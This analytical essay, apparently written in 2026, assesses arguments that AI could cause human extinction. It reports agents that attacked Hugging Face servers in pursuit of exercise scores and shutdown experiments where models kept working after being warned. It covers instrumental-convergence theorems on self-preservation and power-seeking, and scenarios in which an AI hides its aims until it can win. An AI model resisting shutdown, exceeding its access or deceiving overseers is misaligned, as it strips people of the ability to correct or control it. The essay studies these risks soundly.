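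Excessive zeal fits most of the 2026 incidents. Someone told the agents to solve an exercise, and they wouldn't stop. This description is good, and it is consistent with premise 2. The makers wanted the exercise solved within the rules, but the agents pursued a solution whether or not it broke them. Nobody intended that goal, though it is a narrow one. David Thorstad's objection still applies, because an unintended goal has to be strong and dangerous before it threatens anyone's life. An agent willing to attack a stranger's servers for a test score meets a small part of that condition.

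These systems may also have no lasting goals. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack was pursuing its own exercise or helping others with theirs, and nothing suggests that it would have kept the same aim in a different job. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as these did, and a true rogue that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The agents' behavior also varied more with the setting than behavior driven by a deep-seated goal should. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

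Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), goes much further. Lehmann (2026) interviewed him for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* about the fears that followed the rogue-agent incidents. He thinks the public has come to believe that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up to wipe out humanity, which he calls "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants people to focus on nearer risks, such as cybersecurity. His objection works well against Jensen's story, in which the AI gets sick of its trainers as an exploited worker might. It doesn't address the version of premise 2 in which a flawed reward produces a flawed aim, because that version doesn't require the AI to come alive. As far as the records show, the agents at Hugging Face did their damage without any resentment.

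### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | misconduct vanishes when the same choice comes without a dramatic story | misconduct stays the same in dull, realistic settings |
| Contrived scenarios | a large sample of ordinary use contains almost no misconduct | misconduct turns up regularly in ordinary use |
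| Excessive zeal | the agent stops once it has finished the task or has clearly lost permission | the agent carries on after both |
| No lasting goal | an agent's aims change completely with its instructions | an agent steers towards one outcome across unrelated tasks |

The last row matters most for extinction risk, because an AI whose goals end with each task is unlikely to carry out a long plan against humanity. The evidence that unintended goals can last for a whole task is strong, but there is little evidence that they persist beyond it. The best of that evidence is the finding that learning to cheat led to sabotage.

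A better experiment would train two copies of a model, one without the flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. Researchers would then give both copies a wide range of unrelated work, with no score to earn and no sign that anyone was watching. The copy that had learned to cheat would have a lasting goal that came from its training if it alone kept steering towards the same unwanted outcome and found new means whenever researchers blocked the old ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants experiments that would do part of this by removing pieces of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Outsiders can't run them without a lab's help. OpenAI has quarantined the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and even the three investigators couldn't question it.

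## Third premise: goals that set an AI against people

Greg Jensen told a story about an AI that kills its trainers because it is sick of them. The extinction argument doesn't depend on an AI resenting people, because an AI could also harm them if they were in its way or if it had a use for something they need to survive.

Thorstad quotes a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and generated millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The goal covers only the speed of the cure, so the system harms people without any hostility toward them.

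Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would do the same. It refused, and said it would aim to save lives. He thinks that systems trained on human writing understand morality too well to take such an instruction literally. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would misunderstand what people want, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would understand and go ahead anyway, as the agents at Hugging Face did after recognising that their attack was unethical.

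### Instrumental convergence

Russell's example depends on one badly chosen goal. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. This claim is now known as instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the five things Bostrom named as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal is to save whales and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need electricity, and neither can pursue its goal while switched off.

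Russell makes the point about survival by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead (recounted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). A robot that wants only to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop anyone switching it off on the way. This is the usual reply to people who say that an AI will have a survival instinct only if somebody gives it one. The robot doesn't need that instinct to have a reason to resist, because it has to survive to do the job.

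Of the goals on Bostrom's list, acquiring resources threatens people most directly, because they also need land, energy and materials. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that was given a hard mathematical problem and turned the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computers to solve it.

But an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, as Thorstad argued with his example of the bank he wouldn't rob. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

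### A toy case and a theorem

Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or stay on. If it is switched off, it sits in a cupboard. If it stays on, it can count stars, write poems or build bridges. Nobody knows what it wants, so we give each of the four outcomes a value at random, independently and from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best one, and three of the four require staying on. The agent will therefore prefer to stay on with probability 3/4, even if it doesn't value being on for its own sake. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

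Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and consider an agent that always takes the best possible course. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. They take any set of rewards and count the ways of shuffling it among the states, so they don't need to assume that the rewards are drawn at random. In the toy case, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other three outcomes gets it in the remaining 18.

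According to the theorem, where the environment has the right symmetries, at least as many shufflings favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. So for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost can die, which leads to a single "game over" screen, or escape and reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to those situations make escape the best choice, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

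They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the values in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 from being off and 0.75 from the best of the other three outcomes, so it has more power when it stays on.

Staying on costs the agent nothing in this example. If it had to fight its operators first, the fight would use up some of the value:

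| Outcomes behind staying on | No cost | Fight costs 0.25 | Fight costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 99 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

The figures are the probabilities that the agent does better by resisting. They drop quickly as the agent has to give up more to resist, which illustrates Gallow's point about the billion dollars.

### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that their result assumes optimal agents and finite environments. Even the best trained systems rarely find the best course of action. The optimality assumption turned out to matter less than it seemed, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

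A more serious limit is that labs try to choose good rewards rather than shuffling them, and training is supposed to make some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad illustrates this with a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four acts would make him a criminal. We can't infer from this how likely he is to rob her, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from shuffling. The theorem would be a good guide to an AI's conduct if we knew nothing about how the AI got its goals, but we know a fair amount. Premise 2 gives reasons to think training can go wrong, though the failures seen so far don't look like random draws from all possible goals.

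Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in 2023 by considering trained agents. They assumed that training rules out any reward function that would have led to bad performance in training, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the rest. In an unfamiliar situation, most of these functions again favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, under these assumptions, nothing an agent had learned would carry over to new cases. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. Modern models do generalise to such cases, though imperfectly.

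The result of counting outcomes also depends on how we describe them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland offered nine kinds of sheep, the agent in the toy case would stay out of it only 3 times in 12. If the counting argument were right, we could therefore make AI safe by adding enough harmless options to Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see the nine kinds of sheep as much the same, then the number of outcomes doesn't predict what an agent will do.

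This objection is a convincing reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot. The robot has a particular goal, and it can't achieve that goal while off, no matter how many ways there are of being off.

### Gallow, Southan and the replies

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would then be likely to do. In a single choice between two acts, its desires are as likely to favour the first as the second, because random desires are as likely to rate any outcome above average as below it. A bias towards keeping options open appears only when one choice leads to others. In one of his examples, which matches the earlier toy case, an agent sees a different prize each day and must take it or wait. It will almost certainly wait on the first day, since the best prize is probably still to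 come.

But an agent that likes having later choices won't always protect its life. In Gallow's example, the agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger, because doing so leads to more possible futures. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

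Gallow does find that an agent will tend to preserve its own desires. Suppose an agent can choose either of two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will get the first prize if it changes them. If how it gets a prize counts as part of the outcome, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them require it to keep its desires. The probability that the best outcome is one of those two is therefore 2/3. An AI that protected its goals would resist retraining, so this tendency is one of the more worrying items on Bostrom's list.

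It is also the item that Southan, Ward and Semler reject in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails by its own standards, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unmet. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take her two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake that day, while she still wants a blue wall, by skipping a step she needs to get one.

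The critic seems to be right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals, and the agents people worry about mostly do that. Another commenter argued that people will probably build AIs that keep their values, since humans do and current models seem to. Southan replied that the paper denies only that rationality by itself requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan called the commenter's argument strong, provided that superintelligence isn't totally alien to us. If the commenter is right, the dispute makes little difference to a warning about AI that today's labs might build.

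Tarsney offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities, and a rational agent with unknown goals will tend to prefer more power. But often we can't tell which of two positions gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that cares about only one outcome will want the means to bring it about. So the tendency is real, but in many situations it doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. Tarsney also points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is enough to worry about. Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" therefore counts against Jensen's claim that "the rest follows logically", but much less against a warning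 that extinction is possible.

### When people ask an AI to stop

The coffee robot considers only coffee. A real AI might also care about what its operators want, in which case their request that it shut down would change its decision.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its off button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about the consequences. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it tampers with the button after they have asked it to stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

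A request to stop also gives an AI evidence about whether its plan is harmful. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 95% chance of doing good, worth 1, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, worth −10. On average the plan is worth 0.45, so the AI goes ahead. Then its operators ask it to stop. If they would ask in 90% of the disastrous cases and only 10% of the good ones, the request raises the chance of disaster to about 32%. The plan is now worth about −2.5, so the AI should want to be switched off.

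This works only if the AI counts a disaster for people as a disaster. If its unintended goal leaves people out, the AI learns from the request only that someone is about to get in its way. Thorstad answers that an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being that indifferent, and he remarks that his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. The dog is a good example of partial alignment, but it is much weaker than a superintelligence would be and is the product of thousands of years of breeding.

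Labs might also train their agents to have no preference for staying on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without favouring longer or shorter runs, and the agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run. Thorstad objects that these agents pass up a longer run about half the time even when it would bring many more coins, and that companies may not want to buy an agent like that.

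### Shutdown experiments

In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

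The models had been told to solve the problems but had not been told to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if doing so interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

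Some people see a drive for self-preservation in these results, while others think the model was unsure which instruction mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in 2025. When they told three leading models how to let themselves be shut down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder after learning that.

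So confusion, or too much devotion to the task, explains the maths test better than a wish to survive does. Too much devotion isn't entirely reassuring, since the coffee robot also resists only to finish its task. But clear instructions outweighed the task almost every time, which is encouraging. Confusion explains the blackmail experiments less well, since Claude Opus 4 acted against the man replacing it even when it had no assigned goal to protect, though those scenarios were much more contrived.

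Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task, that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models, and that no model had to do anyone serious harm to stay on. The three models that resisted most all date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about agents like those of 2026, which work for days and can hide what they do.

### Trade, obedience or conflict

An AI that wanted more than people had given it could still gain more by working with them than against them. Obedience might be its best way to get resources, because people copy useful systems and give them more computers and more access. States seek power too, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe, but a powerful state doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

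Whether an AI would gain from conflict depends on how likely it is to win and how much it can get peacefully. Suppose it wants computing power, and people will give it a fifth of the world's chips in exchange for its work. If it attacks and wins, it gets all of them, and if it loses, it gets none. An AI that always values twice as many chips twice as much should attack if its chance of winning is above 20%. But if a fifth of the chips already gives it 95% of what it wants, it should attack only if its chance is above 95%. An AI that is easily satisfied is therefore much safer, even if its goals are wrong.

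Tarsney's results suggest the same thing. In his model, near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent, because the agent could then bring about nearly anything it wanted. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, we can predict much less about what an agent will do from the appeal of power. So under premise 3, one AI that is far ahead of everyone else is a greater danger than the same AI among a hundred equals, unless the hundred work together, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

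Peace on these terms may not last. As an AI grows more capable, its chance of winning a conflict rises, and it may need people less as machines take over physical work. People could offer it more, but each side would have to trust the other to keep its promises. An AI that expected to be much stronger next year would have a reason to behave well until then, so a long record of good conduct would be weaker evidence of its goals than it seems. If it expected its makers to replace it next month, it would have a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of winning.

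An AI's decision to attack would depend on its own estimate of its chances of winning, which could be wrong. An AI that overestimated its chances might attack too soon and lose, killing many people and warning the survivors.

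## Fourth premise: people failing to stop it

An AI that attacked too early and lost would leave survivors who knew about the danger. Greg Jensen and Paul Tudor Jones doubt that people will do much before something like that happens. Their doubts are more about governments and companies than about machines, and this is the most distinctive part of the investors' case.

Jensen's comparison of 2026 with February 2020 was about delay. According to Eastmoney, he thinks that slowing the industry down may be the best strategy and that the situation gets more hopeless the longer people wait. Jones relies on the prediction by modellers from the labs that people would act only after 50 or 100 million deaths. According to Podcast Digest, they made this prediction at a closed conference of 35 to 40 people, when he asked how the safety problem would be solved.

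Jones has also given two accounts of how attendees reacted to the proposition about a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity. In his May 2025 television interview, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's unofficial transcript, *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, he says "the vast majority of the room" disagreed. His essay in Time seven weeks later mentions only that four of the top AI developers agreed. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the essay would overestimate how many attendees agreed.

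The modellers are also experts on AI, not on how governments behave. The World Health Organization had counted about 4,300 deaths worldwide when it called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Within a month, governments had told roughly half of humanity to stay at home. People can evidently act long before 50 million have died if they see the deaths coming.

### The lost month

The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January 2020 and decided against declaring an international emergency. The WHO declared one eight days later, but governments failed to grasp that this was its "loudest possible alarm", according to experts quoted in Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), which gives those experts' full findings, calls February a lost month and concludes that governments took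 serious action only after cases had risen dramatically.

By the end of that February the virus had killed nearly 3,000 people, almost all of them in China, and most governments elsewhere still waited. Deaths in one country might not prompt another country's government to act, so Jensen's forecast that people will act once AI starts killing may be too optimistic.

Britain's delay had ordinary causes. In *Module 2 Report*, the second set of findings from the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett blames misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Ministers also had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. It was not clear until 13 March that the true number of cases was several times the earlier estimate, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Nobody had planned for a lockdown. Modelling suggests that if it had begun a week before 23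 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July, a reduction of 48%.

A week's delay matters when infections double about every three days, because they then grow about a thousandfold in a month. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, so the same growth would take 40 months. Task length doesn't measure danger, and automated research could shorten the doubling time. Still, governments have probably had longer to prepare for AI than they had for the virus.

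Governments can act early. The Independent Panel studied 28 countries and found that a few recognised the threat early, responded quickly and kept their epidemics small. New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam were among the countries that tried to contain the virus aggressively. Vaccine research funders moved even faster, and were sponsoring the first candidates by 20 January, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide. "History" therefore supports the claim that most governments, but not all, act late, which is weaker than Jensen's claim.

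### Where AI differs from a virus

Britain's picture of the Covid epidemic improved as it carried out more tests. Testing an AI more often helps less if the AI can recognise a test and behaves better in one, which a virus can't do. The virus did adapt, and the Alpha variant that emerged in Kent in autumn 2020 spread more easily. But it changed by mutation, without working out what ministers would do next, and it still caught all four of the UK's governments unprepared.

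In 2020, New Zealand could also protect itself from COVID-19 by closing its borders. Closed borders can't stop an AI that works over the internet, so a few cautious governments would help their own citizens much less than they did then.

Other differences make AI easier to stop. Nobody owned the virus or knew everywhere it was, whereas a few companies build the most capable AI, in data centres that can be traced through their addresses and electricity bills. Slowing these companies down would not require closing schools or shops. The cost would fall mainly on the companies and their investors, who have a lot of money at stake. Jensen expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a total of $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and wrote that the AI giants were under "existential pressure to invest".

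### The race as a game

A lab can believe that everyone should slow down and still have a good reason to race. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both race or both slow down, they share it equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

If that risk is 20% when one lab races and 40% when both do, a lab that races alone can expect 80% of 80, or 64, which is more than the 50 it would get if both slowed down. If the other lab is already racing, it can expect 30 by joining in and only 16 by holding back. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

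In the next example, the risk rises to 40% when one lab races and 60% when both do. The table shows what the first lab can expect in each case, and the second lab's position is the same.

| First lab's choice | Lower risk, other lab slows | Lower risk, other lab races | Higher risk, other lab slows | Higher risk, other lab races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50 | 16 | 50 | 12 |
| Race | 64 | 30 | 48 | 20 |

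At the higher risk, racing alone is worth slightly less to a lab than slowing down together. But if the other lab races, racing is still better than slowing down. Each lab therefore prefers to slow down only if the other does, which makes this an assurance game. With these payoffs, it becomes one when the risk from one lab racing passes 37.5%.

That threshold is high because the labs count a disaster as winning nothing. If they counted it as a loss of 100, the threshold would fall to about 17%. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a company that acts only for them will tend to accept risks that the public wouldn't. Eastmoney reports that Jensen wants AI developers to be liable for crimes their programs commit. That would bring the risks a company accepts closer to those the public would accept, although nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

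### What verification changes

In the assurance game, a lab keeps racing because it doubts that the other will slow down. It should slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. That confidence is harder to reach with more competitors. If a lab has three rivals who each independently keep their word 90% of the time, the chance that all three do is only 73%. Inspections help by giving each lab a better reason to trust the others.

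In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab would gain by racing even if it were certain its rival had slowed down, so an agreement needs a penalty as well as trust. Suppose each lab slows down only while inspectors confirm that the other has. If they catch a cheat before it gains a lead, the other lab starts racing too, and the cheat can expect 30 instead of 64. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passes 41%, so the inspections can work even if they are far from perfect.

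A government can set the same rule for every lab in its country and inspect them all, but no authority can do this for labs in both the United States and China. Jensen noticed governments joining the race because they saw AI as a source of geopolitical power, and Jones calls fear of China the central reason for "racing with blinders on". Large data centres are hard to hide, but letting a rival inspect what happens inside them means letting it near valuable secrets.

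Jones thinks the fear is exaggerated. If someone uses AI to imperil humanity, he puts the odds at 5% that it will be China and 95% that it will be someone else, because he thinks no leader strong enough to run a country wants that legacy. Those odds are about deliberate misuse, so they don't show that China would avoid an accident. But his reasoning suggests that the two governments could be in an assurance game, because neither would gain anything if everyone died.

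That depends on how much danger each government sees. In September, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Chinese authorities also dismissed the labs' fears, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). Persuading only one of them wouldn't be enough, because a government that feared disaster but expected its rival to race would still do better by racing, 20 against 12. So a warning like Jensen's can be correct and widely believed in one country without slowing anyone down.

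### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

There are good reasons to expect an early warning. Weak systems come before strong ones, and companies use them in many places, so a flaw that would make a superintelligence deadly should first cause trouble in less capable agents. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like an early case. The botnet that Dario Amodei worries about would be a much bigger one, causing enormous damage but leaving nearly everyone alive.

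The main reason to doubt that small incidents would give people enough warning is that an AI able to plan would wait until it expected to win. Developers would notice and correct careless systems but miss any that were patient and deceptive. If the incidents then stopped, the problem might be solved, or the remaining failures might be better hidden. People might also have little time to respond. If AI takes over AI research, a system that can kill thousands might be followed within months by one that can overpower everyone.

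A disaster that comes early enough to serve as a warning helps only if people understand what caused it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after automated software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Airlines elsewhere kept flying the plane, and regulators grounded it worldwide only after a second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed another 157. The cause was a single piece of software that Boeing's engineers could inspect. An accident involving thousands of AI agents might be much harder to explain, and the lab would have a strong incentive to blame the customer using them.

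Deaths that accumulate slowly may prompt little action. Jones's essay cites the more than 800,000 Americans killed by the opioid epidemic, which he blames on a regulator that failed to do its job. In 1937, a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans within weeks, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. People acted quickly because the deaths were sudden and had one obvious cause. An AI disaster could resemble either the opioid epidemic or the 1937 poisonings.

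A government might also respond to an AI disaster in the wrong way, by taking over the labs and then racing harder. Jones often points out that the United States set up the Atomic Energy Commission within 18 months of Hiroshima. But by then atomic bombs had killed well over 100,000 people, and the Commission went on to build thousands more bombs.

The pandemic provides evidence for both sides here too. In the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), a speaker called the pandemic the "Chernobyl moment" of the century, which ought to create the political will to make it the last. But countries didn't adopt a global pandemic agreement until May 2025. Hallett found that Britain repeated many of its spring mistakes in the autumn of 2020, after tens of thousands of deaths, and called this "inexcusable". On the other hand, governments had learned to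 lift restrictions more carefully by 2021. The vaccines came quickly partly because a smaller disaster, the Ebola epidemic that ended in 2016, had led to a new fund for research on dangerous diseases.

### What people did after the incidents of 2026

The incidents since July have tested Jensen's forecast on a small scale, and nobody died in them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations and added monitoring. Martindale reports that by mid-September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much less keen. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the worries were "made up". Constantin describes staff at the labs, US lawmakers and the European Union all calling for limits in the same week that Trump said he wasn't concerned.

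So "no action until AI kills people" is already too strong. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before any of these break-ins. But the companies took only the easier steps on their own and asked for rules before taking the harder step of slowing down. Labs in either of the two games would behave the same way. In December, Jaan Tallinn said that policymakers were becoming more aware of the risks, but that governments' responses still lagged behind the technology, according to The Express Tribune.

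### The case that people would cope

Premise 4 may be wrong even if governments are slow, because they aren't the only ones who can stop an AI. Banks, hospitals, network operators and rival labs have their own reasons to keep intruders out, and they can use AI to do it. An AI trying to take over would have to beat all of them, including defenders with models about as capable as itself. A mistake at any point could also reveal what it was doing.

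Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, build their policy advice on this idea. They want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from shocks of any kind. For instance, companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one would then affect everyone. They prefer competition and openness, with many different systems in use.

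They also expect to have time, because they think adoption will be slow. Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades, according to a podcast summary, Capitalisn't's *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* (2025). Slow adoption leaves people with more ways to stop a faulty AI. For example, a hospital can switch one off only if it still employs doctors who can take over.

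Narayanan and Kapoor think races are a familiar problem and that regulation is a familiar solution. American steamboat companies once competed on speed while their boilers exploded, and meatpackers cut costs in ways that harmed their workers and customers. These companies could leave other people to suffer the consequences of poor safety. Regulation made the companies bear more of those consequences themselves, and safety improved. The same approach later helped make flying one of the safest ways to travel. In the payoff table, a regulator can make racing alone worth less than 50, without anyone having to trust a competitor.

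This is a strong case against the idea that people are helpless, and it fits the agents of 2026 well, since people found and stopped the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It is weaker where the defences share weaknesses. Suppose three checks each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 20 exploits a flaw that all three share, at least one in 20 gets through. Companies that protect themselves with copies of the same model, or with similarly trained models, may have fewer independent defences than it seems. Most of the agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack joined in, but they all came from one lab, so this is little evidence that rival labs' models would do the same.

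The historical record is also a limited guide to AI, because steamboats and aircraft became safe through decades of accidents, each of which left regulators alive and able to try again. AI could follow the same path if its failures grow gradually and people can see them, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that many will. The hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is an AI that improves quickly, hides its aims and faces defenders who rely on closely related AI systems. Separate defences and inspections that rivals trust would help even then, but people would have to put them in place before the first deaths, and Jensen expects no action that early.

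## Fifth premise: loss of control ending in extinction

Premise 5 needs its own argument because people could fail to stop an AI and still survive, either under its rule or in places it has no use for. Even a disaster that killed half of humanity, as in the proposition Paul Tudor Jones described, would leave roughly as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

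The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

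The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because detonating every warhead in the world would still leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction by disease. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate heating could make the whole planet uninhabitable, so the hypothesis failed in that case. However, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls it unclear how AI would help cause this.

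In Vermeer's account, none of these extinctions could happen by accident, and an AI would need four things to cause one:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

He thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

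RAND's result is most reassuring about an AI that attacks while governments still work and people are watching for it. Premise 5 starts later, when people have already failed to stop the AI, so it probably has the control and the means of deception on RAND's list. It may also have plenty of time, since, as Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out, an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry. The main remaining obstacles are that the AI must have the aim of causing extinction and be able to keep operating without people. The aim may be unnecessary if people could die as a side effect of something else the AI was doing, a possibility RAND's three scenarios don't cover.

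### Resources and the cost of sparing people

Resources help with almost any goal, and an AI could take some that people use. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people could take the Earth's energy as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI didn't intend to harm anyone.

Paul Christiano replied that an AI would give up only a tiny share of its resources by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The equivalent for humanity today would be $100 to $100,000 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting animals they have no use for. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them.

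Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, that an AI would need a reason to preserve humans even if doing so took almost none of its resources. You could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you don't. Soares thinks making an AI care even a little about people is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. Christiano finds this far too confident, because preferences form messily and an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it in many ways.

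The comparison with stones seems weak, because labs train AI on human writing and reward it for helping people, and nothing similar teaches people to care about stones. Even if training fails to produce the intended goals, it could still leave AI with some concern for people. But a little concern may not protect many of them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that most of the remaining horses survive because people like them. A similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in human history, but it wouldn't be extinction.

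### A planet changed as a side effect

People in remote places might survive a war or a pandemic, and an AI might not bother to hunt them down. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that forecasters in one tournament on existential risk often made this argument. It replies that the effects of a growing industry, unlike those of a bomb, are not confined to one area, so they could reach everyone.

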